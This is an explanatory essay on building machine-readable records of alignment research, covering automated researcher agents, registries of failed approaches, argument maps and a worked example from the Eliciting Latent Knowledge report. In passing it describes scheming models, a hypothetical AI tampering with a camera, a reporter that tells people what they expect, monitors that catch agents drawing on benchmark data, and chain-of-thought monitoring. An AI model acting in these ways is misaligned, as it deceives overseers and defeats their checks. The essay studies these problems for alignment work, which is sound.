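# Machine-readable records of alignment results, failed approaches and open questions

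## What is a machine-readable research record, and why would alignment need one?

A machine-readable research record is a stored account of research that a program can search, filter and load one piece at a time. The classic example is a database in which every item has the same fields. Because language models can also read ordinary prose, the term now covers essays and archives whose authors expect AI systems to be among their readers. People keep such records so that someone, or a program, can reuse the research.

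Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as people intend and how to tell whether they do. Some failures are familiar to chatbot users, such as a model agreeing with a user's mistake (sycophancy) or complying with a harmful request because the user framed it as a story (a jailbreak). Researchers worry most about scheming, a less visible failure in which a model covertly pursues its own goal while the people testing it believe it is safe.

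Some alignment research is much easier to check than the rest. In the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which looks like ordinary experimental science, from conceptual alignment research, where people test arguments mainly by thinking hard about them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies, which don't. Alignment has many fuzzy tasks because nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see what it does, so researchers measure stand-ins and then argue about what the stand-ins show.

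Carlsmith also gives the usual reason for automating some of the work. If AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI while safety research still depends on a small number of slow humans, safety research falls behind. He lists a shortage of data as one obstacle, since alignment is a young field with few examples of good work to learn from and few experts who can judge new work.

### One working cycle of an automated researcher

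An AI agent is a language model that can run code, search and act over many steps toward a goal. An automated alignment researcher is an agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe one in detail. Their agents run on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and each team of five tries to train a single failure, such as deception, out of a small target model. Before the team starts, four "librarian" agents search the web and write a shared survey of earlier methods. Then each researcher repeats the same cycle:

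1. Read. The agent goes through a briefing on the failure, the shared survey and a leaderboard of scores so far, and searches the web afresh.
2. Propose. It ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its top choice as a "mini-paper", with the motivation, at least five cited works, the training objective and the data. The mini-paper contains no results, and the system freezes the text so that the agent cannot adjust its reasoning after seeing the score. Monitoring models compare the mini-paper with the code and reject the method if the two differ or if the code draws on benchmark data.
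3. Run. The code trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. Score. A separate evaluator works out, for each benchmark, what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the training closed. It takes the geometric mean of those shares, so a method that leaves any one benchmark where it started scores zero overall. It also checks that the model has not lost too much general ability.
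5. Write up. The agent posts the result and its code to a forum where its four colleagues can read them.

Not every team imposes this order. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier group of agents that had a workspace, a forum, a code store and a scoring server, but no set sequence of steps. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues' technical account of the same project, adds that the team kept important logs outside the workspaces so that no agent could delete them by accident. Both this project and Chen and colleagues' study chose problems with a numerical score to improve. Another version of Chen and colleagues' study states this restriction in its title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

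In Chen and colleagues' system, every cycle begins in a fresh session. The model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time, starts without anything the previous session learned, so a memory file keeps a record of past attempts and scores. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, requires the agent to put every experiment, including failures, in a written report, because a result that exists only in the context window disappears when the software compresses or clears the window. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes stricter rules. The agent may add to its records but not rewrite them, it commits its plans before the experiments that use them, and it stores each claim with the evidence and a note on whether the claim is exploratory.

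So agents already keep records of their own runs. The proposals at issue would extend the habit across projects, laboratories and years.

### Three forms of record

**Structured entries.** An entry is one item in a record, such as a claim, a failed attempt or an open question, and a registry is a maintained collection of entries that share the same fields. The survey in Chen and colleagues' system works like a small registry. Each entry gives a method's name, its key insight, when it would or would not help, the training objective, and ordered steps with the settings needed to repeat it. The researchers can add to the survey while they work. Partway through a run on sycophancy, one of them added an entry on using a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher, which limits how much the model forgets during training.

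In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose a larger record for computer science in general. Their research package has one file listing claims that evidence could refute, each with a pointer to its proof, and another listing dead ends, which are approaches the researchers tried or analysed and then abandoned. The main fields of a dead-end entry are the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. An agent can query these fields directly, but somebody has to choose them in advance, and an observation that fits none of them tends to get lost.

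An **argument map** is a graph whose nodes are claims and whose links show which claims support, attack or depend on which others. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, an early example, connects hypotheses about future AI (such as whether systems built like single goal-directed agents have a worthwhile advantage) to the problems and research approaches that depend on them. In *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes*, Zarncke (2026) tried to reduce each open problem to a true-or-false proposition and then drew the dependencies between them. Corrigibility, the property of letting people correct or shut down a system, becomes roughly the proposition that a correction process that works now will survive under pressure. Unlike a list, such a map can show that progress on one claim might unblock several others, though Zarncke cautions that logical order need not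 be a sensible order for research.

The reduction is hard to do well, and a node in a graph can look tidy but contain very little. A commenter who read Zarncke's formal code objected to one theorem about debate, a method in which a judge decides between two arguing AI systems. The commenter said the theorem covered only a single example, in which the judge was wrong and so the verdict was wrong. Zarncke conceded much of this, and by 22 August 2026 he had revised the map in response to feedback.

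**Corpora written for AI readers** are collections of ordinary prose or raw working material that people assemble with models in mind. Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* separates three things people mean by writing for AI: passing on what the writer knows, winning models over to the writer's beliefs, and leaving enough of oneself behind for a later system to simulate. Only the first two bear on research, and the essay is doubtful about both. It argues that summaries will be useful only for a limited time, because models will soon review the evidence themselves. Arguments will matter only if they aren't drowned out by the mass of other text and the model isn't so capable that it doesn't need them.

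That objection seems weaker for experimental results, and weakest for unpublished ones. If nobody reported how an experiment came out, a model can't work out the result by reasoning and has to run the experiment again. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research*, an older proposal, asks for the material behind the papers, such as document edit histories, screen recordings and conversations between researchers, on the grounds that years of thought can go into ten published pages.

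### Why keep one

Liu and colleagues argue for machine-readable records because research branches and backtracks, while papers present it as a straight story that omits failed experiments and rejected hypotheses. They call this loss the Storytelling Tax. An agent that reads ten papers on a problem learns ten approaches that worked but hardly anything about what the researchers abandoned, so it may repeat their failures, as may every other agent that starts from those papers. By Liu and colleagues' count, most of the money spent on a large set of agent runs went to failed ones. Those runs were machine-learning engineering tasks, not alignment research, and a failed run does not necessarily repeat an earlier mistake, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on what shared records could save.

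People have known about this loss for a long time. Journals of negative results were meant to fix it, but Liu and colleagues say they failed because writing up failures was extra work that nobody rewarded. They think agents reduce that work, because when a researcher works through an agent, the conversation already contains the abandoned ideas as text, and software can sort them into entries in the background.

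The other argument is that research agents may try only a narrow range of ideas. Anthropic, summarising Chen and colleagues' study, reports that the agents mostly converged on methods that the research literature favours, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, cites work in which research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do. If this pattern is general, whatever human researchers happened to try and publish early on determines where the agents begin, and the agents' results then join the literature that later agents start from. This is an inference that Anthropic does not draw, and the agents may follow popular methods simply because those methods work.

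Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share errors, and that a safety assessment will be overconfident if it adds up many results that rest on one assumption. They also say that human supervisors are bad at judging whether a body of research is broad enough. A registry that listed the assumptions behind each result would at least let people count how many results depend on the same one. But agents that read the same record also have one more influence in common, so a poor record could narrow the search it was meant to widen.

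### How a record reaches a model

A record can reach a model by three routes, and the same entry can travel by more than one.

The slowest way to give a model the record is to add the text to its training data, so that training adjusts the model's weights. The model can then use whatever it absorbed in every later session without looking anything up. But nobody can locate an entry in the weights, and correcting one takes more training.

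Retrieval means searching a store of text and placing the results in the context window. The shared survey and the web searches in Chen and colleagues' system work this way. Maintainers can correct the store at any time and check logs to see which entry an agent opened. But retrieval depends on the query, so an agent will miss entries it doesn't think to search for.

A briefing avoids that problem because somebody puts the text in the context window before work starts, so the agent is certain to receive it. Chen and colleagues' briefing has five parts: a definition of the failure as a specific behaviour, the scoring rule, the benchmarks with the model's current scores and a one-line hint for each, a warning that a hidden benchmark will re-test the result, and the hard rules. However, a briefing takes up space in the context window, and its author has to guess what the agent will need. Liu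 and colleagues aim for a compromise in which the agent first loads a summary of the package, around 500 tokens (word fragments), and opens further files only if the task calls for them.

All three routes were available at once in Chen and colleagues' study, so it is hard to tell which one led to a given proposal. An agent that proposes a well-known training method may have taken it from the survey or learned it during its own training.

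### From entry to action

A record has uptake when it measurably changes what an agent tries, or how soon or how well the agent succeeds. For that to happen, the agent has to find an entry, read it, accept it and act on it. If the entry is supplied in a briefing, the agent doesn't have to find it. A model never opens an entry in its training data, so finding and reading are not separate steps there.

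Chen and colleagues also collected proposals from human researchers, and one of these contains a usable example. Its author was designing a method against deception in a small model, Gemma-2-2B, and took account of a failure that Razin and colleagues published in 2024. As a registry entry it might look like this:

- Hypothesis: direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one answer over the other, makes the good behaviour more likely.
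- Failure: after DPO on a small set of pairs, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.
- Lesson: with few pairs, consider training toward the good answers only.
- Conditions: small sets of pairs; the figure comes from one model.
- Provenance (who produced the entry, and from what): Razin and colleagues, 2024; the lesson comes from the human researcher's proposal.

*Found* means that the entry turns up in a search or a file listing. An agent working on deception in Gemma has no obvious reason to look for refusals in Llama, so it would miss this entry in an index organized by failure type. An index organized by method would work better, because the agent is likely to search for DPO before using it.

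*Read* means that the text is in the context window when the agent makes its choice. Opening the file an hour earlier may not be enough, because the software may since have compressed the session, keeping "DPO can fail" but dropping "on small sets". *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents lost effective use of their own instructions when their sessions were compressed in this way.

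*Accepted* means that the agent's plan relies on the entry as true and relevant to the case at hand. Sometimes the agent should not accept an entry, as here, where the model and the behaviour are different. Even in Chen and colleagues' own study, some agents switched to preference training because it scored better. An entry that read "preference training fails" would have steered them away from a method that worked. The line on conditions lets an agent tell whether the entry applies to its case.

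*Acted on* means that the agent runs something different. The human proposal clearly makes such a change. Its training objective has no term that pushes against bad answers, and the model's own dishonest outputs are used only to pick out the prompts that need work. The researcher cites the published failure as the reason and ties it to the scoring rule, a geometric mean, under which one benchmark that moves the wrong way wipes out the whole score.

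A stated reason of that kind is good evidence that the earlier result made the difference. An agent's log may not contain such a clear reason, and an agent that avoids DPO after opening the entry might have avoided it anyway. To find out, someone would have to run the same agent on the same problem without the record.

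## Which records of alignment research exist, and what do they store?

Four records each cover enough of alignment research for an agent to start from. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, gathered the full text of papers, forum posts, books and interview transcripts, and volunteers now maintain that collection as the Alignment Research Dataset. Alignment researcher Rohin Shah built a spreadsheet of summaries while writing the weekly Alignment Newsletter. Arb Research publishes a yearly survey of technical safety work. The newest record comes from a forum user called Corm, who had Anthropic's model Claude read and tag close to 4,000 papers and described the result in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026).

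In three of the four records, each entry is a document, while in Arb Research's survey each entry is a research agenda, a line of work that may span many papers and organisations. An agent looking for a single claim or failed attempt has to extract it from the prose.

### What an entry contains

The Alignment Research Dataset stores whole documents. For the earlier version, Kirchner and colleagues' counts by source add up to about 41,600 documents and 89 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once. Two thirds of the documents were posts from LessWrong, a general discussion forum, which they collected mainly as a baseline. The current version has 14,271 documents and includes only selected LessWrong posts. It belongs to Stampy, an AI safety education project whose chatbot retrieves its answers from the dataset.

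The card that documents this version, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, lists 26 fields. Every entry has seven of them: an identifier, the source, the title, the authors, the full text, a link and the publication date. The rest depend on where the document came from, so a forum post can have a score and a paper can have an abstract and a journal reference. An agent can filter on any of these in a line of code, but it has to read the text to find out what a paper assumes or where its method broke down. The dataset has a field for the number of comments on a post but none for the comments themselves. This is a real loss because alignment researchers argue in comment threads, and the objection to Zarncke's theorem about debate, for instance, was a comment.

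Shah's spreadsheet is much smaller and contains more judgement. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), he describes the newsletter as a changelog for the spreadsheet, which sorts papers into categories and gives summaries and opinions. He wants the longer summaries to be good enough that researchers need the original only to study the work in depth. He thinks the opinions are probably the newsletter's key feature. People write papers about ideas they already believe are important, so the opinion of a researcher who didn't do the work helps readers judge how much the result matters. An opinion can also note that a method rests on a doubtful assumption, but a program can't search the opinions for assumptions because they are free prose.

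The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), Arb Research's third annual survey, goes furthest toward recording why people expect an approach to work. A typical entry, on chain-of-thought monitoring (reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour), gives a one-sentence description, a "theory of change", the general approach (engineering), the target case (average rather than worst), the standard alignment problems the work would help with, some researchers' names and the year's outputs. According to its theory of change, monitoring works only if the written reasoning stays faithful to what the model is actually doing. In the entry on adjusting models by optimising their outputs, the theory of change is mostly a list of assumptions, including that a model is unlikely to manage deception without practice.

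So the review stores assumptions, but as prose. To find out which agendas would suffer if models turned out to be good at deception, an agent would have to read the theories of change of seventy-odd agendas and decide which differently worded sentences express the same assumption.

Each entry in Corm's database contains a summary, tags, the year, the authors, and Claude's scores for novelty, applicability and the computing power needed. Corm aimed to make entries short enough that an AI working on a particular problem could read them all and pick out the papers worth reading. Corm says the database was useful for finding datasets for another project, and that it's easy to get an AI to read and synthesise the most relevant papers.

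The table shows which records have fields for the information an agent would need to avoid repeating a mistake. The first row is based on that record's published list of fields, and the others on the makers' descriptions of their entries.

| Record | Claims | Assumptions | Counterexamples | Failure | Reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Dataset | No | No | No | No | No |
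| Newsletter spreadsheet | No; in the summary, as prose | No | No; objections would go in the opinion | No | No |
| Shallow Review | One theory of change per agenda | Within the theory of change, as prose | No; some entries link to critiques | A list of inactive agendas | No |
| Claude-read database | No; in the summary, as prose | No | No | No | No |

The list of inactive agendas, called the "graveyard" in the review, is the only part of these records dedicated to work that stopped. The list is useful, but an agenda can become inactive because the idea was wrong or because its main researcher took another job. An agent deciding whether to try the idea again needs to know which happened.

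### How a paper gets in

These records draw on one another. Kirchner and colleagues began with Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020), where TAI stands for transformative AI. They added papers from two other bibliographies, papers mentioned in Shah's newsletter and papers they found themselves, and copied 420 of the newsletter's summaries. Corm started by asking Claude to find safety papers and any existing lists of them. A paper's appearance in several of these records is therefore weaker evidence of its importance than it seems, because one person's choice may have been copied several times.

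Shah worried about a version of this problem in 2019. Nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so researchers might believe something only because they had read it there, and then take each other's agreement as confirmation. He thought the risk was small because the newsletter covered so much that some readers would forget any one idea. That reason is weaker for agents that all load the same file at the start of a run.

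Hand-made bibliographies tend to cover safety organisations better than unaffiliated researchers. Riedel and Deibel's listed about 360 papers from safety organisations, with fairly thorough coverage, and around 570 other items, with less thorough coverage. They found papers mostly by asking the organisations and checking the references of review articles. A commenter pointed out that the list included *AugMix*, which has co-authors at Google DeepMind, but omitted another paper from the same year by the same first author that had four times as many citations and no DeepMind co-authors. Riedel agreed that the database was biased toward safety organisations and said there was no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers.

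In the first version of Kirchner and colleagues' bibliography, the number of alignment papers on arXiv, the preprint server, fell sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing. They suspected that they had missed newer papers, so they trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on titles and abstracts to find them. Its positive examples were the papers they had already accepted as alignment research, and its negative examples were other papers that these cited. On papers kept out of training, it scored 0.75 on a measure called AUC. Given one paper of each type, it would rank the alignment paper higher about three times in four, compared with half the time for random guessing. They then ran it over the whole artificial intelligence section of arXiv and kept every paper that scored above a cutoff. This added 4,621 papers to the 707 that people had chosen.

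Corm also relied on citations, but in the other direction:

1. Claude searched for safety papers and for existing lists, which produced about 350 papers.
2. Corm collected every paper that cited at least three of those 350, which came to about 8,000.
3. Claude picked out the ones it was confident were about AI safety, about 3,000, and read them.

The method misses older work because a paper from 2020 could cite only those of the 350 that already existed, while a paper from 2025 could cite nearly all of them and so reach three citations much more easily. This is probably why Corm expects most of the missing papers to be from 2020 and 2021. The method also favours research communities that cite the original 350. It may entirely miss a group that works on a relevant problem under a different name and cites its own literature.

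The larger gap is work that isn't on arXiv. Blog posts are underrepresented, according to Corm. In the 2022 dataset, Kirchner and colleagues counted roughly 6,000 items as alignment material before they used the classifier. Only 707 of these were arXiv papers, while 2,138 were posts on the Alignment Forum, a curated site where researchers share early work. Those proportions may have changed since. Kirchner and colleagues also found that theoretical research, on the foundations of alignment or on human values, tended to appear on the Forum, while applied research tended to appear on arXiv. A database built from arXiv citations therefore misses a larger share of the conceptual work than of the experimental work. An agent that relied on it alone would probably overestimate how much of alignment research is experimental.

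### Errors of machine extraction

A model can make mistakes at several points in building a database, and some are much easier to notice than others. If it wrongly leaves out a paper, users see no sign of the mistake. Claude excluded about 5,000 of Corm's 8,000 candidate papers, and any relevant ones among them are missing from the database. If the model gives a paper the wrong tag, the paper is in the database but the obvious search doesn't find it.

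A wrong summary is more dangerous, because an agent might act on it. Even a true summary can mislead the agent if it leaves out a condition, such as the small number of answer pairs in the direct preference optimisation example.

Nobody seems to know how common these errors are in the alignment databases. Corm doesn't report checking a sample of summaries against the papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about 70% of the reading and the more expensive Opus 4.6 did the rest, because Corm switched models to save money, so the quality may vary from entry to entry. Corm also advises readers not to rely much on the scores for novelty and other qualities. *The Guardrail* is a website that uses a Google model to filter new arXiv papers every day. Its creator says the model "isn't perfect" but catches most things. Kirchner and colleagues did measure their 0.75, but for a simple classifier from 2022 that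 didn't write summaries.

How much these errors matter depends on how an agent uses the entry. If it treats the summary as a reason to open the paper, as Corm intends, a bad summary wastes some time or makes the agent miss a paper. If it treats the summary as the result, the error goes into its plan. One easy safeguard is to mark entries that nobody has checked. ETO's *Documentation* describes such a field in AGORA, a dataset of AI laws and policies that isn't about alignment research. The field is true when a model wrote any of the summaries or tags and no person has annotated the document yet. An agent could be told to open the original before relying on a flagged entry. The Alignment Research Dataset has a field for summaries but none for who or what wrote them.

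People make mistakes in records too. The dataset's card provides a citation for Kirchner and colleagues' paper, but it misspells one author's surname and has the wrong arXiv identifier. A person could quickly find the paper by its title, but a program that followed the identifier would get nothing.

### The cost of keeping a registry current

Shah's account of his own hours is the best evidence of how much time it takes to maintain a record carefully by hand. Each issue of the newsletter took 15 to 20 hours, including two to five hours from Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, who also wrote summaries. Over the first year Shah spent 700 to 800 hours on it, and he estimates he would have spent about half of that reading papers anyway. Deciding whether to include a paper took about five minutes, and reading and summarising took up the rest of the time.

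When a commenter suggested that someone maintain an open, exhaustive database of safety research, Shah agreed that it would be valuable but thought a full-time researcher would do more good by doing more research. He wrote that he planned to keep adding links to the spreadsheet, but "it's the summaries that won't keep up". In 2019 he was 95% confident that no company's safety team was keeping such a database for its own use.

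The newsletter fell behind its weekly schedule, reaching issue 145 instead of 157 by the time of the *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021). Part of the gap came from the summer of 2019, when it went out every two weeks until new contributors joined. The episode list of the Alignment Newsletter podcast, an audio version, ends with issue 173 in July 2022.

The other records have had similar trouble. Riedel called the 2020 bibliography "a personal side project" and asked for expert collaborators, perhaps a graduate student. The Alignment Research Dataset depends on volunteers, and in August 2024 the latest of the 302 changes in the file history of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* was nine months old. Arb Research avoids continuous upkeep by starting a new survey every year, so if an approach fails in January, the survey won't show it until the end of the year. Arb spent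 about two hours on each entry, so its seventy-odd agendas would have taken about 150 hours, on top of cutting more than 2,000 collected links to about 700.

Neglecting a registry does the most harm to its coverage of recent papers. Riedel and Deibel counted 73 technical papers from safety organisations in 2019 and 50 in 2020. They couldn't explain the fall, but suspected that it was partly due to the delay before new papers reached them. Such gaps are a problem for agents. A model's training already covers some older papers, so a registry is most useful for work published after the training data ends.

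Language models have made part of this work much easier. In 2020, Riedel wrote that following citations took far too long for the number of papers it found, and that doing it well needed technical expertise that neither Riedel nor his collaborator had. In 2026, Corm, a former quantitative trader new to the field, followed citations across 8,000 papers as one of two projects done in about a month. *The Guardrail* fetches new papers daily without anyone scanning hundreds of abstracts.

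Besides adding papers, maintainers have to update an old entry when a later experiment overturns the result it records. The Alignment Research Dataset has a field for when a document was last modified but none for whether later work refuted it. Maintainers also have to check the summaries that models write. At ten minutes an entry, one person would need nearly 700 hours to check all of Corm's database, about as long as Shah spent on the newsletter in its first year. Checking a random sample of 200 entries would take about 33 hours. If around one summary in ten were wrong, the sample would be large enough to estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points, and an agent could use that estimate to judge how far to trust an entry it hasn't checked.

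## How can a claim, its assumptions and its counterexamples be stored and linked?

An agent can't use the existing databases to find which alignment results rest on a particular assumption, because their entries are whole documents or research agendas. It needs a database in which each claim has its own entry, linked to the claim's assumptions and to anything that counts against it. The best-developed format for such entries comes from general scientific publishing, not alignment research, and the ways of linking them come from logic and safety engineering.

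### One claim per entry

A nanopublication is a single claim published on its own with a record of where it came from. *Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications* (2013) lists four ideas behind the format: split results into minimal pieces, write each piece in a formal notation, attach its source, and treat it as a separate publication. The notation is RDF, a web standard in which every statement has a subject, a predicate and an object, as in "aspirin, relieves, headache".

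A nanopublication has three main parts:

- Assertion: the claim itself.
- Provenance: how somebody arrived at the claim, for instance through a study in a particular paper.
- Publication information: who created this entry, and when.

Provenance is easy to confuse with publication information. In an example from *Nanopublications* (2018), the provenance of an entry about an interaction leads to a study in a 1985 paper, while the publication information covers how somebody turned that finding into triples, perhaps decades later.

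The earlier entry on the failed attempt with direct preference optimisation shows why the split is useful. Its single provenance line covered both a measured fall in refusals, from Razin and colleagues, and a lesson, from another researcher's proposal. As nanopublications, these would be two entries, the first with an experiment as its provenance and the second with only one person's reading of that experiment. If a language model extracted both, its name goes in the publication information. If the model later proves unreliable, a maintainer can find everything it extracted and check it again without casting doubt on Razin and colleagues' experiment.

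Entries can also be permanent. *Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (2022) describes web addresses that contain a code computed from the entry's content, so an edited entry would no longer match its address. An agent that cites such an address in its plan can be sure that the text is still the same a month later. A correction has to be a new entry that points to the old one.

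Objections can be stored in the same format. *A Unified Nanopublication Model for Effective and User-Friendly Access to the Elements* (2020) represents a reviewer's comment as a nanopublication that links to the exact snippet of the article it addresses. If Zarncke's map of open problems worked this way, the commenter's objection to the theorem about debate would be an entry linked to that theorem.

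The Open Research Knowledge Graph, run by the German science library TIB, organizes its records by paper rather than by claim. Contributors describe what a paper adds under properties such as the problem, the method and the result, and the site can compare several papers in a table. For training methods against deception, such a table could show which ones researchers had tried on a large model. This format suits experiments that share a measure better than arguments about what a result means.

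Neither format lets an agent rerun anything. Liu and colleagues criticize nanopublications for this, and their research package stores the code and raw outputs with the claims.

### Three kinds of link

A link is only useful if the program following it knows what it means. Three types cover most of what an alignment record needs:

- *X supports Y* if accepting X gives a reason to believe Y. If X turns out to be false, Y loses some of its backing but may still be true.
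- *X attacks Y* if nobody can reasonably accept both. A counterexample attacks the general claim it is a counterexample to.
- *Y depends on X* if Y needs X. If X is false, the case for Y fails, however much other support Y has.

Engineers already draw such links in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw them, uses differently shaped nodes for claims, evidence and assumptions. Its newest version also lets a reviewer add a node that challenges a claim. Giving an assumption its own node, instead of leaving it in the wording of a claim, lets people attach evidence and challenges directly to it.

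Plain text can hold the same information. Meyer's (2025) thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, uses the Argdown notation, where a plus sign marks each supporting claim listed under the main claim, and a minus sign marks each opposing one. A model can read and write this without special software.

However, a plus sign doesn't always mean support. In *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of the thesis, Meyer adapts the notation so that the hierarchy shows what causes what. One example puts rain under a garden sprinkler with a plus sign, meaning only that rain affects whether the sprinkler runs. In the usual version of that textbook example, rain makes the sprinkler less likely to run, but an agent that read the plus sign as support would conclude that rain makes it more likely. A registry therefore has to define its links in the file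 itself.

### Which claims stand

Once the attacks are in place, a program can work out which claims survive. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the standard theory in 1995, and its most cautious version is a short procedure:

1. Accept every claim that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every claim that an accepted claim attacks.
3. Ignore the attacks made by rejected claims, and go back to step 1. Stop when nothing changes.

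Let F(S) be the set of claims whose every attacker is attacked by some member of S. F(∅) is the set of claims that nothing attacks. Applying F repeatedly, starting from ∅, gives larger sets until one satisfies F(S) = S. The claims in that set are accepted, and any claim they attack is rejected. Some claims may be neither. If two claims attack each other and nothing else attacks either of them, neither enters the set and both stay undecided, which seems right.

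The procedure ignores support, so a claim backed by ten experiments gets the same label as a claim with no evidence if nothing attacks either.

### A worked example: eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and the system picks a plan whose forecast looks good to people. Some plans would tamper with the camera. The predictor must in some sense know about the tampering to forecast the footage correctly, but the people watching can't see it. So the designers train a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

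ARC treats the research as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, a "breaker" describes a case where it fails, and the builder either disputes the case or proposes something new. This makes the report unusually easy to turn into a graph of attacks. Four of its claims form a chain:

- A: A reporter trained on questions that humans can check will answer the rest truthfully.
- B: Training may instead produce a reporter that predicts what a human would say.
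- C: A penalty on complexity rules that out.
- D: The human-predicting reporter may be the simpler one.

B attacks A because a reporter that tells the truth and one that predicts the human's answer do equally well in training. They give the same answers to questions that humans get right, and differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice.

C attacks B by comparing the sizes of two reporters. A reporter that predicts human answers must contain a whole model of how people understand the world. A truthful reporter only needs a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, which intuitively should be shorter. Let H be the complexity of the human-predicting reporter and T(n) that of the dictionary for a predictor with n internal variables. The penalty favours the truthful reporter when T(n) is less than H.

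D attacks C because H is fixed while T(n) can grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, finding the diamond in its internal state could take a very complicated translation. T(n) may then exceed H for some n, and the penalty selects the wrong reporter.

Under the rule, D stands because nothing attacks it. D attacks C, so C falls. C is the only attack on B, so B stands, and therefore A falls.

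Christiano and colleagues also give a reason to doubt their own example. They concede that translation from physics can't become more complex forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity, but add that other mismatches between the AI's concepts and human ones could have the same effect. A record could store the concession as E, an attack on D, and the reply as F, an attack on E.

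| Claim | A to D only | With E | With E and F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the reporter will be truthful | Falls | Stands | Falls |
| B: it may predict human answers | Stands | Falls | Stands |
| C: a complexity penalty prevents this | Falls | Stands | Falls |
| D: the human predictor may be simpler | Stands | Falls | Stands |
| E: physical complexity is finite | | Stands | Falls |
| F: other mismatches would do the same | | | Stands |

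Adding one objection reverses every label in the chain, and adding the reply reverses them again. An agent that loaded the map when it contained E but not F would read that the simplest training method works. E and F come from a single sentence of the report, and an extraction model could easily keep one and drop the other.

The flip is also much less justified than it looks. E limits how large T(n) can get, but that limit could still be far above H, in which case E doesn't affect D. The rule can't represent this, because it either counts an attack in full or leaves it out. F also doesn't show that E is false. The physical world presumably does have finite complexity, and the table lists E as "falls" only because E fails as an objection to D.

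A registry can deal with the second problem by giving the link its own entry. "E attacks D" becomes a claim with an author and a date, and F can attack that claim without disputing E. The registry can then record a common kind of dispute among researchers, in which they accept the same facts but disagree about whether one counts against another.

### How much depends on the wording

The four claims above are stronger than the report's own. Christiano and colleagues write that "perhaps" a reporter trained on easy questions generalises to hard ones, and that "perhaps" a penalty on complexity avoids the bad reporter. If A is weakened to "the reporter might be truthful", B no longer attacks it, since both can be true. The chain works because ARC rejects a method as soon as somebody finds any plausible case in which it fails. "A falls" therefore means that nobody has shown the method to be safe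 in every case, not that the reporter will lie. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that the simple method would work in practice.

Rules for writing tidy claims can remove this information. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes one such rule for nanopublications, AIDA, under which a claim should be atomic, independent, declarative and absolute. An absolute claim leaves out how sure anyone is of it. Liu and colleagues similarly strip hedges from their research packages to save space. Carelessly removing the "may" from D gives "the human-predicting reporter is simpler", which the report never claims. The "may" means that such cases exist, rather than expressing caution, so the right absolute version is "for some predictors, the human-predicting reporter is simpler". This version attacks C as long as C covers all predictors.

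The example also has an assumption that should have its own node. Christiano and colleagues assume that the human labels in the training data contain no errors, so the two reporters do equally well in training and the penalty can decide between them. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human-predicting reporter copies those mistakes and gets the better score. C therefore depends on error-free labels, and evidence that real labels contain errors would defeat it even if D has already been refuted.

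Dung's rule has only attacks, so a program needs to translate C's dependence on its assumption into attacks. The simplest way is to add the claim "the labels contain errors" as an attacker of C. When the map includes E but not F, this new attacker makes C fall, B stand and A fall again. A program couldn't work this out from a record that stored C without its assumption.

### More than one way to save a claim

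B has more than one attacker. Christiano and colleagues consider five kinds of penalty that might steer training toward the truthful reporter and give a counterexample to each, though they are much surer of some counterexamples than of others.

| Penalise the reporter for | Counterexample | How sure they are |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | With a large enough predictor, truthful translation is the more complex | Think essentially every version is vulnerable |
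| Computation time | Predicting the human's answer may not take much computation | Say this one "offers much more hope" for the builder |
| Relying on the last steps of the predictor's computation | What the human will believe may be clear before what is true | State no such doubt |
| Working with many different predictors | A bad reporter can memorise one predictor and give nonsense for all others | Limit it to predictors that are simple to describe |
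| Inconsistent answers across situations | A bad reporter can learn to look consistent | Call their argument far from watertight |

A stands if any one of the five penalties stands, so the case against A needs all five counterexamples to hold. A flat list of ten claims wouldn't make this obvious. The graph also shows where effort would matter most, because settling whether the computation or consistency counterexamples work would achieve more than refuting another objection to the complexity penalty. The labels alone don't show this, since the rule would reject all five penalties with equal confidence, so each counterexample needs a field for how confidently its source states it.

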